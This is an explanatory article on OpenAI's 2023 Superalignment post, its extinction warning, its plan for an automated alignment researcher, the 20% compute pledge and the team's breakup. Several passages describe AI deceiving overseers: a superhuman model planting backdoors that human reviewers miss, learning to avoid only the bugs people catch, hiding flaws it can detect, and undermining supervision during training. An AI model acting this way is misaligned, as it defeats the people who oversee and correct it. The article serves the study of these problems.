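# OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment post and its warning of human disempowerment or extinction

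## What the post said

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published "Introducing Superalignment" on its website on 5 July 2023. The post announced a new research group, the Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The post lists the team's two leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, as its authors, and credits Leopold Aschenbrenner and unnamed "others from the Superalignment team" as contributors.

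People quote two sentences from the post far more than the rest. Near the top, after a sentence about the problems that superintelligence could help solve, Leike and Sutskever wrote: "But the vast power of superintelligence could also be very dangerous ..." A few lines later, they wrote, "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI ..." Short versions of the second sentence tend to drop "Currently", which dates the admission to July 2023, and the closing clause, which shows that they meant an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it, rather than one that obeys a malicious owner.

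"Superintelligence" here means AI much smarter than humans. That is well above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to follow human intent and values.

### The company and its earlier warnings

When the post appeared, ChatGPT was seven months old and, according to The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, the fastest growing app in history. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Leike, its head of alignment, had come from the AI laboratory DeepMind in early 2021. He had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, but he and Sutskever wrote in the post that it would not be enough. In an interview about two weeks later with Rob Wiblin of 80,000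 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Leike recalled working on RLHF with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

OpenAI's leaders had discussed extinction before the 2023 post. In 2015, before he co-founded the company, chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also described a mechanism that is missing from the 2023 post, in which a machine could wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal that requires the resources they use. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, Altman noted that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious, and promised that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential".

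On 22 May 2023, Altman, Sutskever and their co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) of "the possibility of existential risk" and proposed an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. They called the technical side of making superintelligence safe "an open research question". On 30 May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Sutskever and their OpenAI colleagues Mira Murati, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba signed it.

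Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'*, reported the complaint that chief executives were using warnings of extinction to distract from misinformation and other present harms. Altman's 2015 post counts against that reading, at least in his case, because he wrote it before he had an AI company to defend.

The first famous sentence of the July post repeated what the company's leaders had already said several times. The second went further than they had before. Leike and Sutskever wrote that "we don't have a solution," which leaves little room to think the problem is nearly settled, as an "open research question" could be. They also gave a reason for this claim.

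### Why human feedback would stop working

Their reasoning is short enough to set out in four steps.

1. Superintelligence seems far off but could arrive this decade.
2. Current alignment techniques, RLHF among them, rely on people's ability to supervise AI.
3. People will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are.
4. So current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", and the field needs new breakthroughs.

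In RLHF, a model produces several answers to a request, a person marks the best one, and training makes similar answers more likely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper by members of the team, calls RLHF very effective as long as evaluators can tell whether the model has behaved well. Leike thought that condition mostly held in 2023, because the tasks people gave ChatGPT were not very complex.

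A reviewer comparing two versions of a twenty-line function can read both, run both and pick the better one. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a superhuman model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The reviewer can run the program and sample a few files, but she cannot read it all. Suppose one version is sound and the other has a backdoor, a concealed way in for an attacker, in a file she never opened. If the two look equally good to her, she gives them the same score, and training on her scores does not favor the sound one. If the version with the backdoor looks tidier, she scores it higher, and training makes backdoors more likely.

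Many rounds of this training make the problem worse. Leike pointed out to Wiblin that the scores carry information about which bugs the reviewers catch and miss. A model could learn either "don't write bugs" or "don't write bugs that humans find", and its scores would be the same.

The steps are not equally well supported. Step one is a belief that the post doesn't back with a forecast, but the date affects only how urgent the problem is, not the rest of the argument. Step two just describes how RLHF works. The argument depends most on step three, which Leike and Sutskever asserted without argument. That step has to be limited to the claim that people cannot supervise such systems *unaided*, because Leike holds that checking work is generally easier than producing it, and much of his remedy depends on that.

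Step four generalizes from RLHF to current techniques as a whole. Burns and colleagues partly support this by noting that Constitutional AI, which replaces some human feedback with AI feedback, still includes an initial phase of RLHF. They also stated the conclusion more cautiously, writing that techniques like RLHF "may scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work.

The biggest gap in the post's argument is between all this and extinction. A system that nobody can check will not necessarily do harm, and the post doesn't explain how one would disempower anybody. Wiblin raised a version of this doubt with Leike, who co-wrote the post. He described a model that trainers catch lying nine times out of ten and mistakenly reward the tenth time. Some people expect such a model to develop a general aversion to lying, as most humans do, while others expect it to lie whenever it can get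 away with it. Leike answered that "we don't know" and that the way to find out was to run experiments.

### An AI system to do the research

Leike and Sutskever's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as the humans in the field, rather than have people align superintelligence directly. OpenAI would align that system first, run it on a lot of computing power (the company pledged a fifth of what it had secured to date), and have it align a somewhat smarter successor, which would do the same in turn. Altman had sketched the idea in February, writing that OpenAI would eventually use AI to help come up with better alignment techniques.

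The approach is attractive because its first step is much smaller than the whole problem. Leike told Wiblin that aligning a vastly smarter system might be too hard for any living human, but that aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier. The approach could also speed up research. In a longer technical interview, Daniel Filan's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described handing over one type of task after another until AI did 99 or 99.9 percent of the work, at which point research output might be a hundred or a thousand times as large.

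The plan for aligning the first automated researcher has three parts.

The post called for **a training method that scales**, which has two parts. The first is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI. In the software example, a second model reads the million lines and points to a suspicious passage, so the reviewer only has to check whether the bug is real. The second is generalization, in which trainers supervise a model on tasks they can judge and researchers study whether the good behavior carries over to tasks they can't.

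**Validation** means testing the finished model with methods that played no part in its training, since a model that has trained on a test will pass it whether or not it is aligned. The post lists automated searches for bad behavior and for bad "internals", meaning signs of trouble inside the network. The second kind of search was at an early stage. OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in the much older GPT-2, and Leike told Filan that the explanations generally weren't very good.

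The team planned to stress-test its techniques by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the techniques caught them. Leike wanted to give these models harmless secret goals, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, so that a model that went undetected would do no damage.

Filan questioned the first part. If people train the assistant by approving of its critiques, it may learn to write critiques that merely sound good, which is the original problem again. Leike said the concern was valid and one of the key things to figure out. He described a test in which researchers train one copy of a model to tell sound code from code with a planted flaw, and ask another copy to describe any flaws in writing. If the first copy detects many flaws that the second doesn't mention, the model's written critiques leave out flaws that it can detect. A small gap between the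 two would be "somewhat reassuring", he said.

Filan's other objection, to the whole scheme, was that an AI system able to invent alignment methods would have to be creative, good at planning and well versed in how AI goes wrong, so it might already be dangerous, and aligning it might be most of the job. Leike replied that the order in which models gain such skills is an empirical question, and that people could give the system small, self-contained tasks that need no long-run goals, with a human judging whether each suggestion looks promising. That seems right for writing and running experiments, but less convincing for choosing what to research next. Leike said that experts disagree about the most promising directions, so a human who has to approve the system's choice of direction is in the same position as the reviewer with a million lines of code. Leike called the plan "somewhat crazy"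 but also the best one available.

### The footnotes

Three footnotes qualify the text, and quotations rarely include them. Footnote A explains why the post refers to "superintelligence" rather than "AGI". OpenAI was very unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it aimed at the harder target.

According to footnote B, current methods depend on at least two assumptions besides human supervision that might not last: that models will keep behaving well once they are in use, and that they can't detect and undermine supervision during training. The plan also relies heavily on the second assumption, because a model that could recognize a test would weaken the validation and the stress tests.

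In footnote C, Leike and Sutskever wrote that they would consider the problem solved only once their evidence and arguments had persuaded "the machine learning and safety community" of it. Leike told Filan that they needed to persuade people outside OpenAI because it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe. He added that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's systems because it was part of OpenAI.

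He worried most about a system whose alignment nobody could measure. He described a company with a model that is probably safe, a few experts who still have doubts, and a product that would earn something like a billion dollars a week. The company holds off for a week, and then another, while the experts' checks stay inconclusive and the commercial pressure grows. Footnote C is meant for that situation, but it does not define the community or specify how much of it has to agree. If confidence fell short of "very high", OpenAI hoped that its findings would at least let it and everyone else "plan appropriately".

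### The limits of the claim

The first famous sentence uses "could" twice, and the post contains no probability of extinction or of anything else. The post is about superintelligence, not ChatGPT. Leike and Sutskever described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's efforts on the safety of current models, and six weeks earlier OpenAI's leaders had compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. The team took on only part of the problem of superintelligence. Leike told Filan that it was looking for a way to align one AI system with one set of human values. It left to others the questions of whose values those should be and how to prevent misuse, though the post does mention the need for new institutions of governance.

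The post also gave reasons for optimism. It called alignment "a tractable machine learning problem" and cited promising preliminary experiments, better measures of progress and the ability to study many of the difficulties in existing models. Leike was 85 percent confident that some version of the plan would eventually succeed, up from about 60 percent a year before. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15 percent, but for success within four years, which is a harder test. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of extinction.

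The post is also a job advertisement. Its opening summary ends with an appeal for "excellent ML researchers and engineers", and its last section, "Join us", urges machine learning experts who have never worked on alignment to switch fields and apply. Leike told Filan that the team had about 20 people that July and might have 30 by the end of the year. Recruiting is easier when a problem sounds both important and solvable, so the post's optimism calls for some caution. The warning calls for less, because it had already appeared in statements that were not meant to recruit anyone.

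## How the sentences have been quoted

Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* and a SiliconANGLE report quoted the first sentence word for word on the day of the post. Two days later, The Washington Times (2023) quoted both sentences, including "Currently" and the clause about going rogue, along with some of the post's optimism. SiliconANGLE and The Washington Times named Sutskever and Leike as the writers, while Engadget credited OpenAI. None of the three attributed the words to Altman or changed "could" to "will".

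The journalists' own wording was less precise. The Washington Times wrote that OpenAI's brightest minds "have no plan to stop" an AI apocalypse, although Leike and Sutskever said they lacked a solution and spent most of the post describing a plan. The Decoder's *Superalignment* understated the warning, reducing extinction to "unintended consequences for humanity".

People who already worried about AI risk welcomed the post's openness. One reader on a web forum about the subject thought it was the frankest official statement on extinction that any AI company had made. 80,000 Hours quoted both sentences to introduce Wiblin's interview with Leike but left out one "could".

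The least accurate version appeared in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a May 2024 Fortune report by the magazine's AI editor on the end of the Superalignment team. It paraphrased the first sentence and misquoted two words of the second.

| The post | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "could also be very dangerous, and could lead to" | Wiblin: "could also be very dangerous, and lead to" | Drops the second "could" |
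| "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling" | Kahn: "We don't have a solution for steering and controlling" | Drops "Currently"; "or" becomes "and" |
| "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" | Kahn: "seeking to kill or enslave people" | Adds an intention to harm |
| The same words | The Washington Times: "enslaving or eliminating mankind" | Turns disempowerment into enslavement |
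| "much smarter than humans" | Kahn: "smarter than all humans combined" | Raises the level of ability |

Some of these changes hardly matter. In the 80,000 Hours version, the remaining "could" still covers both verbs. Kahn's "and" even weakens the sentence slightly, since someone who cannot both steer and control a system might still be able to do one of the two. Dropping "Currently" removes the hint that a solution might come, though Kahn did give the date of the announcement.

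He misreads the first sentence. The post doesn't say that a superintelligence would set out to hurt anyone, and Sutskever had rejected that idea in 2019, in a remark that the campaign group ControlAI reproduces on its website. He said that AI was not going to "actively hate humans and want to harm them" but would be too powerful, and compared the situation to how humans treat animals. Disempowerment doesn't require an enslaver either. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes a disaster in which people slowly hand more and more control to machines, until one morning they find that they have no say over their own future.

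### Use in politics

American politicians and campaigners often quote AI leaders' warnings, but usually not the ones in the Superalignment post. ControlAI's page has eight quotations from Altman, two from Sutskever and one from Leike, none of them from the July 2023 post. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023, supported her testimony with a footnote of alarming remarks by Altman, Sutskever and others, which also came from other sources.

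At the same hearing, in September 2024, William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told the senators, "No one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). This is close to the second sentence but does not quote it. His claim is broader than the post's because it refers to AGI rather than superintelligence, and to everyone rather than "we".

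In a letter of 22 July 2024, U.S. Senator Brian Schatz and four Senate colleagues cited a different passage of the post, asking Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on AI safety research. This overstated the pledge, which covered only superintelligence alignment and only the computing power OpenAI had secured by the time of the post. SiliconANGLE had also overstated it on the day the post was published, reporting that it covered a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would have over the next four years.

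In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the centers' local effects. Its findings include a list of warnings from AI leaders. For OpenAI, Sanders used a 2023 sentence about the need for coordination between developers and credited it to Altman alone. The sentence comes from *Governance of superintelligence*, an OpenAI text with three authors, and not from the July post.

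That August, Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman and the heads of rival AI companies Anthropic and Meta, urging them to "stand by your words" and pause. In OpenAI's case, he was referring to a 2025 promise to "halt further development" of dangerously capable AI until strong safeguards were in place. His office cited that promise again in September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

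The choice of quotations makes sense because a senator can hold a company to a promise, and the two famous sentences contain none. They also lack a number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, and that estimate appears in Toner's footnote, on ControlAI's page and in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). A figure is easier to repeat than "could", but it can be distorted just as easily. Axios presented Amodei's estimate as the chance that AI could destroy humanity, a narrower event than the one he described.

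### Admission or advertisement

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he no longer thought it possible to develop AI safely. Sanders responded that "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future, as Common Dreams reported. Many people who quote OpenAI's 2023 post also treat it as an admission. Calling a statement an admission implies that it is true and that the speaker had a reason to keep quiet.

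OpenAI was the best authority on what it knew how to do, so "we don't have a solution" is good evidence that the company had none in July 2023. It is weaker evidence about other laboratories. The sentence about extinction is a forecast about a kind of system that nobody had built. Leike and Sutskever understood the technology far better than most people, so their opinion is worth having. The quotation shows that these two senior researchers considered extinction possible enough to write about, and that OpenAI published the warning under its own name. It doesn't show that they were right, or how large they thought the danger was.

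It is harder to settle whether they had a reason to keep quiet. Lawyers give extra weight to a "statement against interest" because people rarely invent claims that damage themselves. A company normally plays down the dangers of its products, so a warning from one seems to deserve the same extra weight.

Several people with inside knowledge support this reading. Toner told the senators that outsiders often dismiss talk of AGI as "a marketing ploy", but that the scientists and engineers working on it are entirely serious. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that, according to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, some industry leaders had expressed their fears in private before they signed the center's statement that May. Because those earlier remarks were private, they could not have served as marketing. Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's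 at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade.

The best evidence about the post itself comes from Leike. In March 2023, while OpenAI was selling language models to businesses, he publicly asked whether it was wise to rush to integrate such "immature technology" into the whole economy. He later told Wiblin that it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later. Neither remark helped OpenAI, and someone exaggerating danger for the company's benefit would have had little reason to make them.

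Critics have read the warning as a distraction since the day it was published. Engadget ended its report that day by urging readers to be skeptical of the new team, arguing that companies like OpenAI, by directing attention to "hypothetical risks that may never materialize", push regulation into the future and away from the effects of AI on jobs, misinformation and copyright. Bove had reported much the same complaint about the May statement. Others suspect the warning was a sales pitch, because it implies that OpenAI's product is very powerful and because the post was also trying to hire people who would find that exciting.

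OpenAI has since used a version of this charge against a competitor. In April 2026 its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea of control by a small elite. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reported the memo and a reply from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who called that description a caricature. Dresser also predicted that OpenAI's "positive message" would win over time, so at least by 2026 she evidently didn't think fear was the better way to sell AI.

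The idea that the warnings were a bid for favorable regulation has mixed support. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer column and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, believes that the chief executives "were being honest" about new risks. But he also lists OpenAI's efforts against regulation, including lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for the most advanced AI, and trying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. If OpenAI had wanted strict rules that would burden smaller rivals, it would hardly have fought them. Its record better fits Engadget's theory that talk of distant dangers is a way to gain time. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that the researchers who wrote the post and the people who lobbied for the company wanted different things.

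Evidence of Leike's sincerity doesn't answer Engadget's complaint, however, because a sincere warning can still distract legislators. At the same time, a company's motive for issuing a warning is not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

The appeal to statements against interest is stronger for one of the sentences than for the other. A company that sells chatbots risks little by warning about a future superintelligence. It was riskier for OpenAI to write that nobody at the company knew how to control such a system. In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers had signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Less than four months later, OpenAI's own researchers gave the signatories an argument for that pause.

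### The call to stop

Liron Shapira, the founder of Relationship Hero, made that argument within the month, in a July 2023 opinion piece for The Information headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". He pointed out that a member of the new team had nicknamed it the "notkilleveryoneism" team. People who think their product might kill everyone, and who don't know how to prevent that, could take the obvious precaution of not building it.

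OpenAI's reply starts with the benefits of AI. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the company was founded on the belief that safe AI "offers tremendous possibilities for humanity". In *Governance of superintelligence*, he and his co-authors added that stopping the technology would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

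Leike explained to Wiblin why a halt would be difficult in practice. OpenAI could decide not to train a more capable model, but its competitors would carry on. If the five leading companies all promised to stop, new startups would take their place, and because chips keep improving, the cost of training a record-breaking model would fall every year. A lasting halt would therefore have to include the chip companies, and then the firms that make chip-printing machines. Leike left open the possibility of such a halt, saying that humanity can do a lot if it really wants to. But he didn't want to count on it, and he aimed to solve alignment even if nobody got any extra time.

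Another argument for staying at the frontier is that people who want to study alignment problems in the most capable models need access to those models. A company that stopped building would gradually lose that access unless its rivals shared theirs.

According to Common Dreams, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, said in 2026 that developers who believe in the danger carry on because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, and Amodei has said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to Sanders's data center bill. Both statements fit Leike's description of a coordination problem, in which each developer waits for the others.

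American politicians see China as the most important rival. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported concern in Washington that regulation could hamper American companies in competing with China. It also reported that some companies were trying to contain their AI systems instead of slowing development. Toner told the Senate in 2024 that the argument about competition with China was much weaker than it looked, because Chinese developers were far from overtaking the United States.

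Leike's reasoning is a good answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI could prevent superintelligence by stopping alone, but it isn't yet a reason for OpenAI to build it. OpenAI must also be more careful than whoever would take its place, and the benefits of its safety work must outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the race. Leike partly conceded the point about speed when he said ChatGPT had probably come out too early. The post contained one sign of care that outsiders could hope to measure, the promise of a fifth of the company's computing power.

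## The compute pledge and the end of the team

"Compute" means the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Research teams compete for it with one another and with the company's products, so a guaranteed share is valuable. Leike posted in July 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

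### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" means the 20% is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it secured later don't count. Leike also limited the pledge to compute "secured so far" in his interview with Filan, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

How much compute this came to in any one year is unclear. OpenAI could have meant to set aside a fifth of its July 2023 computing capacity for all four years, or to spread a single year's worth of that fifth over the four years. One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn, the Fortune editor, that nobody explained to the team which it was. The pledge might have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

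A made-up example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and the amount it could use then doubled every year, from 100 in the first year to 800 in the fourth. The table gives the units set aside for superintelligence alignment each year, with their share of the company's compute in brackets.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) | Total |
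|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.25%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 |
| A fifth of all the company's compute | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 |

The amount in the bottom row is fifteen times the amount in the top row. The words "to date" rule out the bottom row's reading, but many people understood the pledge that way. A South China Morning Post headline described the team's mission as taking up a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

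Leike and Sutskever also left open who would use the compute. They dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team their "chief basic research bet" and said they expected "many teams to contribute". So OpenAI could give some of the compute to other groups and still keep its pledge, as long as those groups worked on aligning superintelligence. But the opening summary announces the team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, so it was natural to assume that the compute was for the team.

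The pledge runs for four years, until July 2027, with no yearly minimum. Taken literally, it would have allowed OpenAI to give the team almost nothing in the first year.

### What the team received

Kahn's report of 21 May 2024, published days after the team ended, is the main public evidence of what happened to the pledge. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter.

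Between those meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said the company's leaders routinely turned the Superalignment team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Others took part in the decisions, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, who had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. According to one source, the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish some research. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

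All the sources were anonymous. They told Kahn they were afraid of losing their jobs, their vested shares in OpenAI, or both. The fear of losing shares was reasonable, because the company's exit agreements let it take back the shares of former employees who criticized it in public. Altman said afterward that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. The sources' account is somewhat more credible because so many of them agreed, and because they gave details about budget cycles and named executives that OpenAI could easily have denied. But people close to a research team nearly always think it needs more chips, and the sources may not have known what else the company's leaders had to supply.

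A bigger weakness is that nobody told Kahn how much compute the team did receive. If OpenAI had chosen to spread the compute evenly over the four years, the team would have been due only about 5 percent in its first year, which is consistent with "never close to 20 percent". The headline's claim that OpenAI "never delivered" is therefore too strong, because less than eleven months of the four-year promise had passed. Kahn's reporting does support the narrower criticism that OpenAI advertised a large commitment, never worked out with the team how to meet it, and then refused the team's requests.

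The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five of them said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the firing and told Altman about it himself. After the staff rebelled, he said he regretted it, and he left the board. He never returned to work at OpenAI. Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work, although some reports said he was leading the team remotely. Kahn's sources also said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute.

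The remaining source said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts can be true, since an early shortage could have worsened, but they point to different causes. If the shortage dates from July 2023, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the compute it had promised. If it began in November, the team may have gone short mainly because its backer had lost a fight with the chief executive.

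### May 2024

Sutskever's departure became public on the evening of Tuesday, 14 May 2024, when *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported it. On Friday, 17 May, Leike wrote "Yesterday was my last day" in a post that Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reproduced. Kahn put the Friday announcement two days after Sutskever's exit, but it came three days after the news of that exit, and one day after Leike's last day at work on Thursday.

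Sutskever's parting statement was much more positive than Leike's. Sutskever said he was confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In his Friday thread, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". He thought that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". For the past few months, he wrote, his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

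Leike's thread is better evidence than an anonymous account in one respect, because he ran the team, knew what it had asked for and put his name to the complaint. But he was a party to the dispute and gave no figures. His claim about compute was milder than Kahn's headline a few days later. He wrote "sometimes" and "the past few months", which fits a shortage that became serious after November, and he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20 percent pledge.

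Bloomberg reported the same Friday that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Kahn wrote that after Leike resigned, the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports OpenAI's explanation that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, and had begun doing so "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI had started to break up the team while Leike still led it, and the change was not just a response to losing two leaders in a week.

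Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across their companies, and all of them argued that safety work should happen everywhere rather than in one separate team. That is reasonable, since a safety method is of little use if the people who train the models ignore it. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and influence over decisions. The Superalignment team's history weakens their case, because it was a dedicated team with a public promise of compute and, if Kahn's sources are right, it still couldn't get the chips. But a separate team does make a shortage easier to see, because once 25 people have moved to other groups, it is hard even for insiders to add up how much compute goes to aligning superintelligence.

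Altman replied within hours that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do", and on Saturday Brockman posted a longer reply signed "Sam and Greg". They thanked Leike, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Neither reply addressed the complaint about compute. Kahn interpreted the longer reply as a shift in emphasis from theoretical methods for future models to testing the models OpenAI was developing. The July 2023 post had also proposed experiments on existing models, but to find methods for much smarter systems.

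Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that the departure of the team's two leaders showed the company had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. He considered OpenAI the best place in the world for someone worried about AI to work, because it had the strongest models to study and plenty of money. He reasoned that people who sincerely believed in the danger would leave only if the company had stopped supporting that work. He rejected the possibility that the team had simply become obsolete, because both leaders could have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

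Salib's argument fits Leike well but Sutskever less well, since Sutskever had been away from work for six months after trying to remove his boss. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reported that he explained his exit in an October 2025 deposition by saying he "had a big new vision". Salib also treated the end of the team as the end of the work, but OpenAI denied that the work had ended.

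### The pledge restated

In a July 2024 letter, U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still meant to honor the pledge and, if so, what steps it was taking. They asked what percentage of its compute went to safety research only if the answer was no, so the company could avoid giving a number by answering yes.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, NDTV (2024) reported. On 1 August, Altman posted that "as we said last july" OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company".

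OpenAI had not said quite that in July 2023. Altman was right that the post never reserved the compute for a single team, but OpenAI did dedicate it to superintelligence alignment, which the post described as an addition to the company's existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If the 20 percent can go to any safety effort, the filters and tests that a chatbot company needs anyway will count toward it. OpenAI could then meet the 2024 version of the pledge without using any of the compute on the problem that Leike and Sutskever wrote about.

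The August statements show that OpenAI still accepted a 20 percent commitment of some kind after the team was gone. They are poor evidence that it was meeting the commitment, because neither Kwon nor Altman is reported to have given a figure for what it had spent.

### Where the people and the work went

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024 to continue the same line of research. Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, on 19 June, as Fortune (2024) reported.

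In late May OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, presented it as a new team "with the same charge" as the old one, but its job was oversight rather than research. It would advise the board on safety decisions, starting with a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards. Altman sat on the committee with three other directors, so he would help review decisions he had made as chief executive.

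More researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, estimated that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety there and that only about 16 remained by August. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, listed several who had left, including Collin Burns, the first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and John Schulman, a co-founder. Kokotajlo thought they were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, though he had quit before most of them and admitted he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. He also said some former members of the Superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in OpenAI, which partly supports the company's account of the reorganization. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman the company was proud of its safety record.

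In September 2024 Altman announced a "mission alignment" team under Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher. It was set up to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone and, despite its name, did not replace the Superalignment team. By early 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the mission alignment team too, moved its seven members to other groups and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

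### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and several witnesses testified about OpenAI's approach to safety. Sworn testimony has advantages over an anonymous interview, because witnesses can be punished for lying and cross-examined. But lawyers choose the witnesses and the questions, and neither side had much need to establish how many chips the Superalignment team had received in 2023.

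Sutskever testified on 11 May that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" for the board. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had considered acting to remove Altman for at least a year before the vote of November 2023. If his dates are right, he was already considering this when he put his name to the July 2023 post, which promised compute from a company run by a man he didn't trust. That would mean the conflict between them was older than the team, which makes it a little easier to believe the source who told Kahn that the compute shortages were too. It doesn't show that Altman intended to withhold the compute.

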